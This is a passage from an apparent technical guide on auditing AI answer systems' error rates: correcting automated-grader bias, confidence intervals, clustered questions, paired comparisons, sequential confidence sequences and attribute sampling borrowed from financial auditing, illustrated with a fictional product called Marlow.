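The share of answers that a grader flags depends on its detection rate d, its false-alarm rate f and the true error rate e, just as it does for a human annotator. (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls d and f the true-positive and false-positive rates.) On average,

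flagged share = d × e + f × (1 − e)

The right-hand side equals f + (d − f) × e. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by d − f gives

true error rate = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect screening test. It works only if d is greater than f. If the two are equal, the grader flags wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so its flags carry no information.

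Suppose a grader with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 10% of the answers from a rival of Marlow's. The corrected error rate is (10 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5.9%. In 10,000 answers, about 588 would be wrong, and the grader would flag 529 of them. It would also flag 471 of the 9,412 correct answers, for a total of 1,000 flagged answers.

### Uncertainty from the calibration sample

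The auditor has to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the grader have judged. If the 5% false-alarm rate came from five false alarms in 100 correct answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, the corrected error rate is 9.5%. With a false-alarm rate above 10%, the corrected error rate is negative, and the auditor would report it as zero. The data are therefore consistent with any error rate from 0 to about 9.5%, even if the detection rate and the share of answers flagged are known exactly.

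A very small check is almost useless for estimating a grader's false-alarm rate. If a grader raised no false alarms on 25 correct answers, about as many as in Oumi's published check, its true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They work with accuracy, so their "specificity" is the detection rate and their "sensitivity" is one minus the false-alarm rate. Converted to error rates, their approximate variance is

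variance = [g(1 − g) / n + e² × d(1 − d) / w + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f) / c] / (d − f)²

Here g is the flagged share, n is the number of answers that only the grader judges, and w and c are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration sample. The three terms in the square brackets come from uncertainty about the flagged share, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

For the rival, suppose n is 10,000 and both w and c are 100. An auditor who ignored the grader's mistakes would report an error rate of 10%, with an interval of 9.4% to 10.6%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also adjusts for small samples, runs from 0% to about 9.9%. About 97% of the variance comes from the false-alarm term, so grading a million more answers would barely narrow the interval.

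In their simulations, Lee and colleagues used a grader with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the grader's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also show how to divide a calibration sample between wrong and correct answers. For 200 answers from the rival, their rule gives about 27 wrong and 173 correct, which lowers the standard error from 2.4 points to 1.9. People must judge answers to find out which are wrong, so getting exactly this mix takes extra work. That work is hardly worthwhile here, because a random sample of 200 contains about 12 wrong and 188 correct answers and gives nearly the same standard error.

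### Having people judge a random subsample

The auditor can use those 200 human verdicts differently. Survey statisticians sometimes take a cheap measurement of everyone and an expensive one of a random subset, a design called two-phase sampling. Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to the outputs of AI models. Instead of trying to build a better grader, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the auditor accepts that the grader is biased and uses the human verdicts to measure the bias:

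estimate = flagged share of all answers + (people's error rate − flagged share) in the subsample

The estimate takes the share of all answers that the grader flags, subtracts the share it flags in a random subsample, and adds the error rate that people find in that subsample. The two flagged shares are equal on average, so they cancel out and leave the error rate that people would find if they judged every answer. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the grader is.

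Suppose the grader flags 10% of the rival's 10,000 answers, and people judge a random 200 of them:

| | People: wrong | People: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Grader passed | 2 | 174 | 176 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

People found 7% of the answers in the subsample wrong and the grader flagged 12%, so the grader's flagged share was five points too high. Subtracting five points from 10% gives an estimate of 5%.

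This simple version relies on the grader too heavily. The subsample happened to contain more flagged answers than average (12% instead of 10%), but only half of the flagged answers were really wrong. A tuned version multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ:

estimate = people's error rate + λ × (flagged share of all answers − flagged share of the subsample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the simple version. When the subsample is a small part of the whole, the best λ is close to the share of flagged answers that are wrong minus the share of passed answers that are wrong. Here the best λ is about 50% − 1.1%, or 0.49, so the estimate is 7% − 0.49 × 2%, or 6.0%.

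The auditor can get the same result by treating flagged and passed answers as two strata. Half of the flagged 10% are wrong, as are 1.1% of the other 90%, so the overall error rate is 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1.1%, which is again 6.0%.

The next table compares four ways of using the 200 human verdicts. The estimates come from this one subsample. The standard errors measure how far each method's estimate would typically be from the true rate of 5.9% over many subsamples.

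| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts alone | 7.0% | 1.7 points |
| Correction formula | 4.5% | 1.9 |
| Simple adjustment (λ = 1) | 5.0% | 1.6 |
| Tuned adjustment | 6.0% | 1.2 |

The correction formula is the least precise of the four methods, even though it uses 10,000 grader verdicts that the first method doesn't use. The tuned adjustment is as precise as having people judge about 350 random answers, so using the grader saves people from judging about 150 of them.

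This ordering holds beyond the example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples the simple adjustment is always more precise than the correction formula, unless the grader is perfect, and that no method based on the same data is more precise than the tuned version. They also tested the methods on data in which people had chosen the better of two chatbots' replies. With human verdicts on 10% of the data, or about 40 to 50 comparisons, the 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the correction formula, 35 to 44 with the simple adjustment and 27 to 30 with the tuned one.

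All of these methods treat people's verdicts as the truth, so the subsample needs the double annotation and adjudication that any human-judged sample does.

### When a grader is worth using

With the correction formula, a grader often saves no human work. Choi and colleagues had eight AI models check one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of a grader and a model under test. They found only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro (a set of multiple-choice exam questions) and none on MMMU-Pro (a similar set with images) in which calibrating the grader would take fewer human verdicts than judging a random sample directly.

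A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human verdicts as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 89% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and cut the human work by about a third. Even in the six favourable pairings of grader and answering model, the grader saved money only if a human verdict cost more than a break-even amount, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

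Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven graders beat human checking alone on one set of chatbot comparisons, though one did on an easier set. Their formula shows why graders are less helpful for measuring low error rates. If a grader is equally accurate on wrong and correct answers, and the auditor can run it on unlimited answers, it helps at Marlow's error rate of 7.3% only if its false-alarm rate is below about 5.6%. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is just under 1%. As a rule of thumb, the false-alarm rate has to be lower than the error rate being measured.

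The tuned adjustment largely avoids this problem. If the grader is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on people's verdicts, so the grader does little harm in a reasonably large sample. The tuned adjustment is therefore the better default whenever people can judge a random sample of the answers under audit. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) supports using graders in place of people in some low-stakes settings with well-defined criteria, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

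### Reusing a grader's error rates

The correction formula's one advantage is that it can work with an old calibration sample. Suppose an update halves the rival's error rate from 5.9% to 2.9%, while the grader's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The flagged share falls to 7.5%. With the grader's old rates, the formula gives the correct error rate, (7.5 − 5) / 85 = 2.9%. If the auditor reuses the old human verdicts in the adjustments, the simple version wrongly gives 3.4% and the tuned version 4.6%, ignoring chance error, because both rely on relationships that change with the error rate.

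Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason. But it is safe only if the grader's detection and false-alarm rates really do stay the same, and they may well change when the answers do. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias. If the true rates for a particular system are d′ and f′, but the auditor uses d and f from elsewhere, the corrected error rate is off by

[e × (d′ − d) + (1 − e) × (f′ − f)] / (d − f)

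Suppose a second rival also has an error rate of 5.9%, but its longer answers raise the grader's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. If the correction still assumes 5%, the rival's corrected error rate is 9.2%, more than 50% higher than that of an equally accurate competitor. A grader biased towards this system that caught only 75% of its errors, instead of 90%, would lower the corrected rate by about one percentage point. Changes in the false-alarm rate have a larger effect because correct answers greatly outnumber wrong ones.

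Length can have a much larger effect than this. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. Three graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successful attempts among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. In their own partly simulated test, Ameur and colleagues corrected four agents' results with one shared pair of error rates. The estimated success rates were off by up to 24.5 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. The method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 tries. Having people judge a random subset of each agent's results kept the bias below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

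A shared correction can also rank two models wrongly, with a confidence interval that excludes a tie. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the truth. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The tuned adjustment, which used separate human-checked answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of about 6 to 24 points that excluded the true value.

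The trouble came from the gap between the grader's detection and false-alarm rates (Youden's index). The gap was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction formula divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every error in the inputs.

Fiedler concludes that sharing calibration across models "cannot be a default design choice". An auditor who wants to share calibration should first estimate the gap for each system, with a confidence interval. A clear difference between the gaps rules out sharing, but sharing can be unsafe even when no clear difference is found. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the gaps for the same grader, and the two models were almost equally accurate. With the shared correction, Gemma still came out 8.9 points behind the other model,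 with an interval that excluded zero.

Sharing one calibration between two systems saves money, because calibrating each separately takes twice as many human verdicts. For a published ranking, separate calibration is usually worth the extra cost. It also accounts for favouritism by the grader, since a grader that is lenient towards one system will catch a smaller share of the errors in that system's human-checked sample.

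### Choosing which answers people check

Difficult cases reveal the most about a grader's weaknesses but give a misleading picture of its accuracy. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and used an automated grader to flag replies that made unsupported claims about them. When a follow-up message neutrally asked the model to reconsider, the grader's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.67 in a sample rich in hard cases and 0.96 in a balanced sample meant to represent the whole study.

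Both figures are rough. The second is based on only 24 flags, and the 95% intervals are 0.45 to 0.83 and 0.80 to 0.99. Another AI model, not a person, decided which flags were right. But the direction of the difference is plausible, since a sample of borderline replies will contain more of the grader's mistakes. If an auditor measured a false-alarm rate of 15% on hard cases and applied it to the rival's flagged share of 10%, the corrected error rate would be negative.

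The wording of the follow-up message may also affect the false-alarm rate, which ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six versions of the conversation, although the samples were small enough for chance to explain the differences. Crayton tried correcting a comparison of two wordings for the grader's mistakes. The corrected difference was 3 points, with a wide interval of −15 to +20 because the grader's error rates were estimated from only 48 replies per wording. An auditor can still search hard cases for unexpected failures, but should estimate the grader's error rates from a random sample of the answers under audit.

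Auditors can sample at random and still use information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Choi and colleagues, for example, formed their strata from the model's stated confidence, which was often far too high. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 points and the worst by almost 60. This did not bias the estimates, because stratified estimates stay unbiased even when the sorting is imperfect.

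Checking only the low-confidence answers is a mistake. Suppose Marlow reports high confidence in 80% of its answers and gets 4% of those wrong, compared with 20.5% of the rest. The confident answers then contain 44% of all its errors. If the auditor samples both groups by Neyman's rule, the audit needs about 17% fewer checks than a simple random sample would for the same precision. Many products don't show a confidence score, but an auditor can have the grader produce one instead.

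The grader's flags can guide the sample in the same way. For the rival's answers, Neyman's rule would assign about 81 of 200 human checks to flagged answers and 119 to passed ones, whereas a random sample would average 20 and 180. This split lowers the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.9, the same precision as having people judge about 700 random answers.

Only about one passed answer in 150 is wrong, so there is a 46% chance that the 119 passed answers people check will include no errors. The auditor would then estimate that the grader misses no errors, and would calculate a standard error that is too small. Checking 50 flagged and 150 passed answers lowers that chance to 37% with almost no loss of precision. To lower it to 5%, people would have to check about 460 passed answers.

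## Stating the uncertainty of the result

A count such as 73 wrong answers in 1,000 gives an error rate and a confidence interval. The interval's width depends on the formula and on whether the auditor accounts for how the questions were chosen. The interval covers only chance error, so a complete result also includes how far other kinds of error could move the rate.

### Three formulas for the interval

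The textbook formula for a 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the number of answers. With one error in 50 answers, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although an error rate cannot be negative. With no errors in 50, the interval contains only 0%, although 50 correct answers cannot show that the system is never wrong.

The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the observed rate. A sample that happens to contain few errors then looks more precise than it is. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, instead contains every true rate p that satisfies

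|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true rate is 10%, for example, the standard error for 50 answers is 4.2 percentage points. An observed rate of 2% is then only 1.9 standard errors away, so 10% stays in the interval. The textbook formula uses the standard error at 2%, which is 2.0 points, and so treats 10% as four standard errors away. Solving the inequality for p gives the limits, with z = 1.96:

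(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval uses the probability of each possible number of errors. If an audit finds one error in 50 answers, the lower limit is the true error rate at which a sample of 50 would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least one error. The upper limit is the rate at which the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing at most one.

| Errors found | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
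|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 in 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.35% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 73 in 1,000 | 5.7% to 8.9% | 5.8% to 9.1% | 5.8% to 9.1% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains the true rate slightly more than 95% of the time for some rates and slightly less for others, which is why *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* calls it a "coverage interval" instead of a "confidence interval". The Wilson interval is a sensible default for an audit, and NIST's *Confidence intervals* describes it as dependable for almost any sample size and error rate.

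The textbook formula can fail in large samples too. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, when the true rate is 0.5%, the formula's 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of samples at either size. The upper limit for these samples is just above 0.5% with 591 observations but just below it with 592, so their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

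Researchers in AI evaluation took up these questions late. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that benchmark reports put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was due to chance. Miller proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set, and printing a standard error, calculated with the textbook formula, beneath every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, replied that this formula is unreliable for the small, specialised benchmarks that are increasingly common. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

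Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The simplest Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every error rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, and gives 0.5% to 10.4% for one error in 50. Given that assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way. Few auditors would consider a 90% error rate as likely as a 5% one, but in a large sample the starting assumption barely affects the result.

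### Answers that share a question

All these formulas assume independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The design effect measures the resulting loss of information. It is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample with the same number of answers. When each question has m answers,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. To derive the formula, let each answer have variance σ². Two answers to the same question then have covariance ρσ², so the sum of m answers to that question has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent answers. When the number of answers varies between questions, the average is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty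 in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

The auditor can divide the number of answers by the design effect to get the effective sample size, then use that as n in Wilson's formula. The EBU and BBC study had 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions, or about 90 per question. Its ρ is unknown, so the next table gives the interval around the headline figure of 45% for several values of ρ.

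| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,709 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 972 | ±3.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 273 | ±5.9 |
| 0.25 | 23.3 | 116 | ±9.0 |

With a ρ of 0.1, the study provides about as much information as 273 independent answers, and the interval for the headline figure is roughly 39% to 51%. Testing more assistants on the same questions would barely narrow this interval. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by ρ, so even a million answers to these 30 questions would be equivalent to no more than 300 independent ones.

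Measured correlations (ρ) vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, used about 45 variants of each question, generated from a single rule, and ρ was about 0.9. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, so the benchmark could not distinguish between three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

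Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical and social experiments, gives the example of a ρ of 0.01. This raises the standard error by about 4% when each group has ten observations and more than triples it when each has 1,000.

An auditor who has the individual verdicts can calculate a clustered standard error without estimating ρ. For each question, the auditor subtracts the overall error rate from each verdict (1 for wrong, 0 for correct), adds up the differences, and squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of answers. Miller found that this made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading benchmark that asks many questions about each passage. The method needs many questions, though. In small simulated samples, Bowyer and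 colleagues found that clustered intervals also contained the true rate too rarely, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters performed well.

### Questions that nobody drew at random

The interval of 39% to 51% treats the EBU's 30 questions as a random sample from a larger set, but they were not chosen at random. At best, the interval applies to other questions that the EBU might have chosen in the same way.

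No formula can extend the confidence interval to cover everything people ask about the news. Every formula calculates the interval's width from the variation among the answers the auditor collected, and those answers carry no information about questions that had no chance of selection. Doubling the width might happen to bring the true error rate inside the interval, but the auditor could not tell from the data whether it had.

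### These questions, or all questions like them

An auditor who repeats questions faces a similar choice between estimating the error rate on one fixed list and estimating it on the population the list came from. Suppose Marlow's auditor draws 1,000 questions and asks each five times. With the variances estimated earlier for repeated questions, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points for those 1,000 questions but 0.68 for the full population of Marlow's questions. Both are correct, but an auditor who publishes the smaller one has to say that it applies only to the list.

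In NIST's report AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the corresponding measures benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. They tested ways of calculating intervals for both on 22 models and three benchmarks. Besides simple averages, they used generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every system together. In its simplest form, such a model is

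log(q / (1 − q)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

where q is the chance of a correct answer. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, so each system's results help to estimate how hard the questions are for the others.

NIST illustrates the results with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The estimates of accuracy were similar whichever method produced them, but the intervals were not:

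| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with a standard error based on the number of questions | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average that uses repeated answers to each question | Valid and narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, with extra assumptions |

Some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model scored higher than a rival's on the benchmark, even when the evidence is too weak to show that it would score higher on similar questions.

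A mixed model works better for an audit of many systems than for an audit of one, because a single system provides less data for separating hard questions from unlucky answers. It can also identify unusual questions worth rechecking. On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the 22 models. Stratifying questions by human-rated difficulty may therefore add little precision.

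### Comparing two systems

Suppose Marlow and a rival answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Rival wrong | Rival correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow wrong | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| Marlow correct | 14 | 913 | 927 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Marlow's interval is 5.8% to 9.1% and the rival's is 4.6% to 7.5%. It is tempting to conclude from the overlap that the difference could easily be due to chance. But the systems often fail on the same hard questions, and those failures cancel out in a comparison. The gap depends only on the 42 questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If b and c are the two counts, 28 and 14, then

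standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The paired comparison gives a gap of 1.4 points with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.7, so the rival is probably more accurate. An auditor who ignored the pairing would get an interval of −0.8 to 3.6. To match the paired precision with separate samples, the auditor would need about 2,950 questions for each system.

The auditor can also work out beforehand how many shared questions a comparison needs. Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

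n = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one question / δ²

In Miller's example, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. Marlow and its rival differ by less, so an audit would need about 1,670 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.4 points. With 1,000 questions, the chance is about 58%, so the auditor who found the gap above could easily have missed it.

Shared questions widen the interval for a single system's error rate but usually narrow the interval for the difference between two systems. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies no cluster penalty when it compares models that answered the same prompts. Groups of related questions can still widen the interval for a difference if one system's lead comes from a few subjects. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14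 subjects as clusters. The median design effect for the difference was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5.

### Many comparisons and rankings

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally accurate, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. An audit that compares dozens of topics to find those where Marlow does worst has the same problem.

The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally accurate. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni compares each with 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, so only the smallest passes. Holm compares the smallest with 0.05 / 3, the next with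 0.05 / 2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first failure, and all three pass.

The correction for multiple comparisons works only if the p-values are valid. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each. When they treated the tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. Clustering the results by repository and using Holm's method reduced this to 3.5%.

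A ranking combines many comparisons, so it should show which of them the data support. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are clearly worse. Suppose an audit of four products finds that A is clearly better than C and D, and B is clearly better than D, but settles nothing else:

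| Product | Order by measured error rate | Ranks consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 to 4 |

A headline that named A the most accurate product would go beyond the evidence, because B could be better.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Auditors who look at early results may want to stop once the interval is narrow or a difference is clear. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. Each further look is another chance for the interval to exclude the true rate. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 tasks. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits.

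A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and in at least 95% of audits every interval in the series contains the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the auditor can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. The confidence sequence succeeded in 199 of the 200 simulated audits. Its intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, so an auditor who will look only once should use an ordinary one.

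An auditor can build a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler who bets on whether each answer is correct. To test whether Marlow's error rate could be 15%, the gambler starts with 1 crown and bets at odds that would be fair if the rate were 15%. One such bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.075 after a correct answer and by 0.575 after a wrong one. It is fair because the average multiplier at a 15% error rate is 0.85 × 1.075 + 0.15 × 0.575 = 1. If the rate is 15%, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 40 crowns to 1 in 40. After 130 correct answers and ten wrong ones, the gambler has about 48 crowns, so the auditor rules out 15%.

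The auditor repeats this test for every possible rate, with one bet that errors are rarer than that rate and another that they are more common. The interval consists of the rates that neither bet has ruled out. Each bet has at most a 2.5% chance of ever ruling out the true rate, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains it.

Choosing better which items to check can greatly reduce the number of human checks a sequential audit needs. In work from October 2026, Lin and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in 33,403 wildlife records to within two percentage points, using a median of 603 expert reviews compared with 4,021 for an earlier confidence sequence. Their method chooses records partly by Neyman's rule, and the interval stays valid even if the predictions behind that choice are poor. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations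 with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated graders. At first every answer has the same chance of a human check, and later the chance depends on the results of earlier checks.

The guarantee holds only if the error rate stays the same during the audit. Ameur and colleagues warn that their version fails if the provider updates the system partway through. *SLICE* (2026) describes a test for whether a provider is secretly sending some API queries to a cheaper model. The auditor repeatedly asks for a random number. Each model returns some numbers more often than others, so the replies show what share of queries the other model answered.

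Stopping early can also change the population. An auditor who stops collecting answers on 12 June has not measured the error rate for June. It is safer to collect the whole month's sample first, have people judge the answers in random order, and use the confidence sequence to decide when they can stop judging.

### Reporting what the interval leaves out

The auditor should publish, alongside the interval, a table of the sources of error that the interval doesn't cover, with a plausible range for each and the evidence for that range. Suppose Marlow's auditors drew 1,030 entries from the June log and could use 1,000 of them. An automated grader flagged 200 answers and passed 800. People judged all the flagged answers and 300 of the passed ones, and found 73 errors, all among the flagged answers.

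| Source of error | Evidence | Possible change to the 7.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The log omits deleted chats, about 4% of all answers. Their error rate is probably between 5% and 20% | −0.1 to +0.5 points |
| Lost answers | 30 entries had lost the answer's text. These answers were probably wrong between half and three times as often as the rest | −0.1 to +0.4 |
| Labelling | A recheck suggests that annotators missed 2% to 10% of the errors, and that up to four of the 73 were correct answers | −0.3 to +0.8 |
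| Automated grader | People found no errors in 300 passed answers, so up to 1.3% of the 500 unchecked ones may be wrong | 0 to +0.6 |
| All four | Every source at its limit in the same direction | −0.5 to +2.3 |

The ranges are mostly informed judgements, so the auditors should not include them in the 95% interval. Adding the last row to the ends of the Wilson interval gives 5.3% to 11.4%, but this is a cautious outer range with no stated probability. Most of the possible changes are upward, so the 7.3% estimate is more likely too low than too high. Where the auditors have no evidence, they can use worst-case bounds, which for the lost answers would be 7.1% and 10.0%.

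The table also shows where more work would help. Having people check the other 500 passed answers would remove the grader's row from the table. Running the same grader on them again would help much less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

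### A model results statement

Marlow's auditors could report their result like this:

> In June, an estimated 7.3% of Marlow's answers contained at least one false statement. The auditors drew 1,030 answers at random from Marlow's log, and 73 of the 1,000 usable answers were wrong. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is 5.8% to 9.1% and covers only the chance error from sampling. Deleted chats, lost answers, and mistakes by annotators and the automated grader could lower the estimate by up to 0.5 percentage points or raise it by up to 2.3. The result covers all versions of Marlow in use in June, with users' chosen settings, but not later versions.

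For a headline, "about 7% of Marlow's answers in June contained an error" is accurate enough. "Marlow is wrong 7.3% of the time" leaves out the month and the rule, and its decimal place suggests more precision than the audit achieved.

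## Testing a claimed error rate with methods from financial and election auditing

Suppose Marlow's provider advertises that no more than 5% of its answers contain a false statement. An auditor could estimate the error rate and let readers compare it with the claim. Testing the claim directly can require far fewer answers, but it gives a pass-or-fail result instead of a precise rate. Financial auditors and election officials routinely run such tests, and much of their method also applies to answer systems.

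An audit can support a claimed error rate, contradict it, or be inconclusive. If a provider claims an error rate of at most 5%, an auditor might check 200 random answers and accept a 5% risk of wrongly supporting the claim and a 5% risk of wrongly contradicting it. Four errors or fewer would support the claim, because a product with an error rate above 5% would rarely do so well. Sixteen or more would contradict it. Any number from five to 15 would be inconclusive, so a provider can fail to prove a true claim.

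### Attribute sampling

In attribute sampling, each item either passes or fails. Financial auditors use it to check a company's controls, such as whether a manager approved every payment. PCAOB's *AS 2315* sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, which the PCAOB (Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) regulates. The international standard, ISA 530, and AU-C 530, which covers other American audits, use much the same ideas. The auditor chooses three numbers before drawing the sample:

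- The **tolerable rate** is the highest failure rate that the auditor will accept. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more if there will be other evidence.
- The **expected rate** is the auditor's guess at the true rate, from earlier audits or a small pilot.
- The **risk of wrongly accepting** is the chance that the sample passes although the true rate is above the tolerable one. The PCAOB gives 5% to 10% as an example.

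For an answer system, the tolerable error rate should come from the provider's claim or a regulator's standard. The 5% rate that accountants often use has no bearing on how many wrong answers about medicine are acceptable.

The sample size follows from the tolerable rate and the risk. If exactly 5% of Marlow's answers are wrong, n random answers are all correct with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest sample that keeps the risk below 5% when the auditor allows no errors. If the auditor allows one error, the chance of passing is

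0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The second term covers the n ways of getting exactly one error. The total is 5.2% for 92 answers and just under 5% for 93. If the true rate is higher than 5%, the chance of passing is lower still.

If the audit allows no errors in the sample, the sample size is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable error rate. A limit of 1% needs 299 answers, and a limit of 0.1%, which might suit dangerous advice, needs 2,995. The size of the population hardly matters, so 59 answers would be enough for a 5% limit whether Marlow gave 10 million answers a month or 10 billion.

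The PCAOB gives an example close to this calculation. It says that with a 5% limit and no failures among 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true failure rate exceeding the limit is acceptably low, but two or more failures may make that risk unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover exactly one failure. A population with a 5% failure rate would produce one failure or none in 19% of such samples, so an auditor who wants to limit the risk to 5% should not accept a sample with one failure.

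### Choosing how many errors to allow

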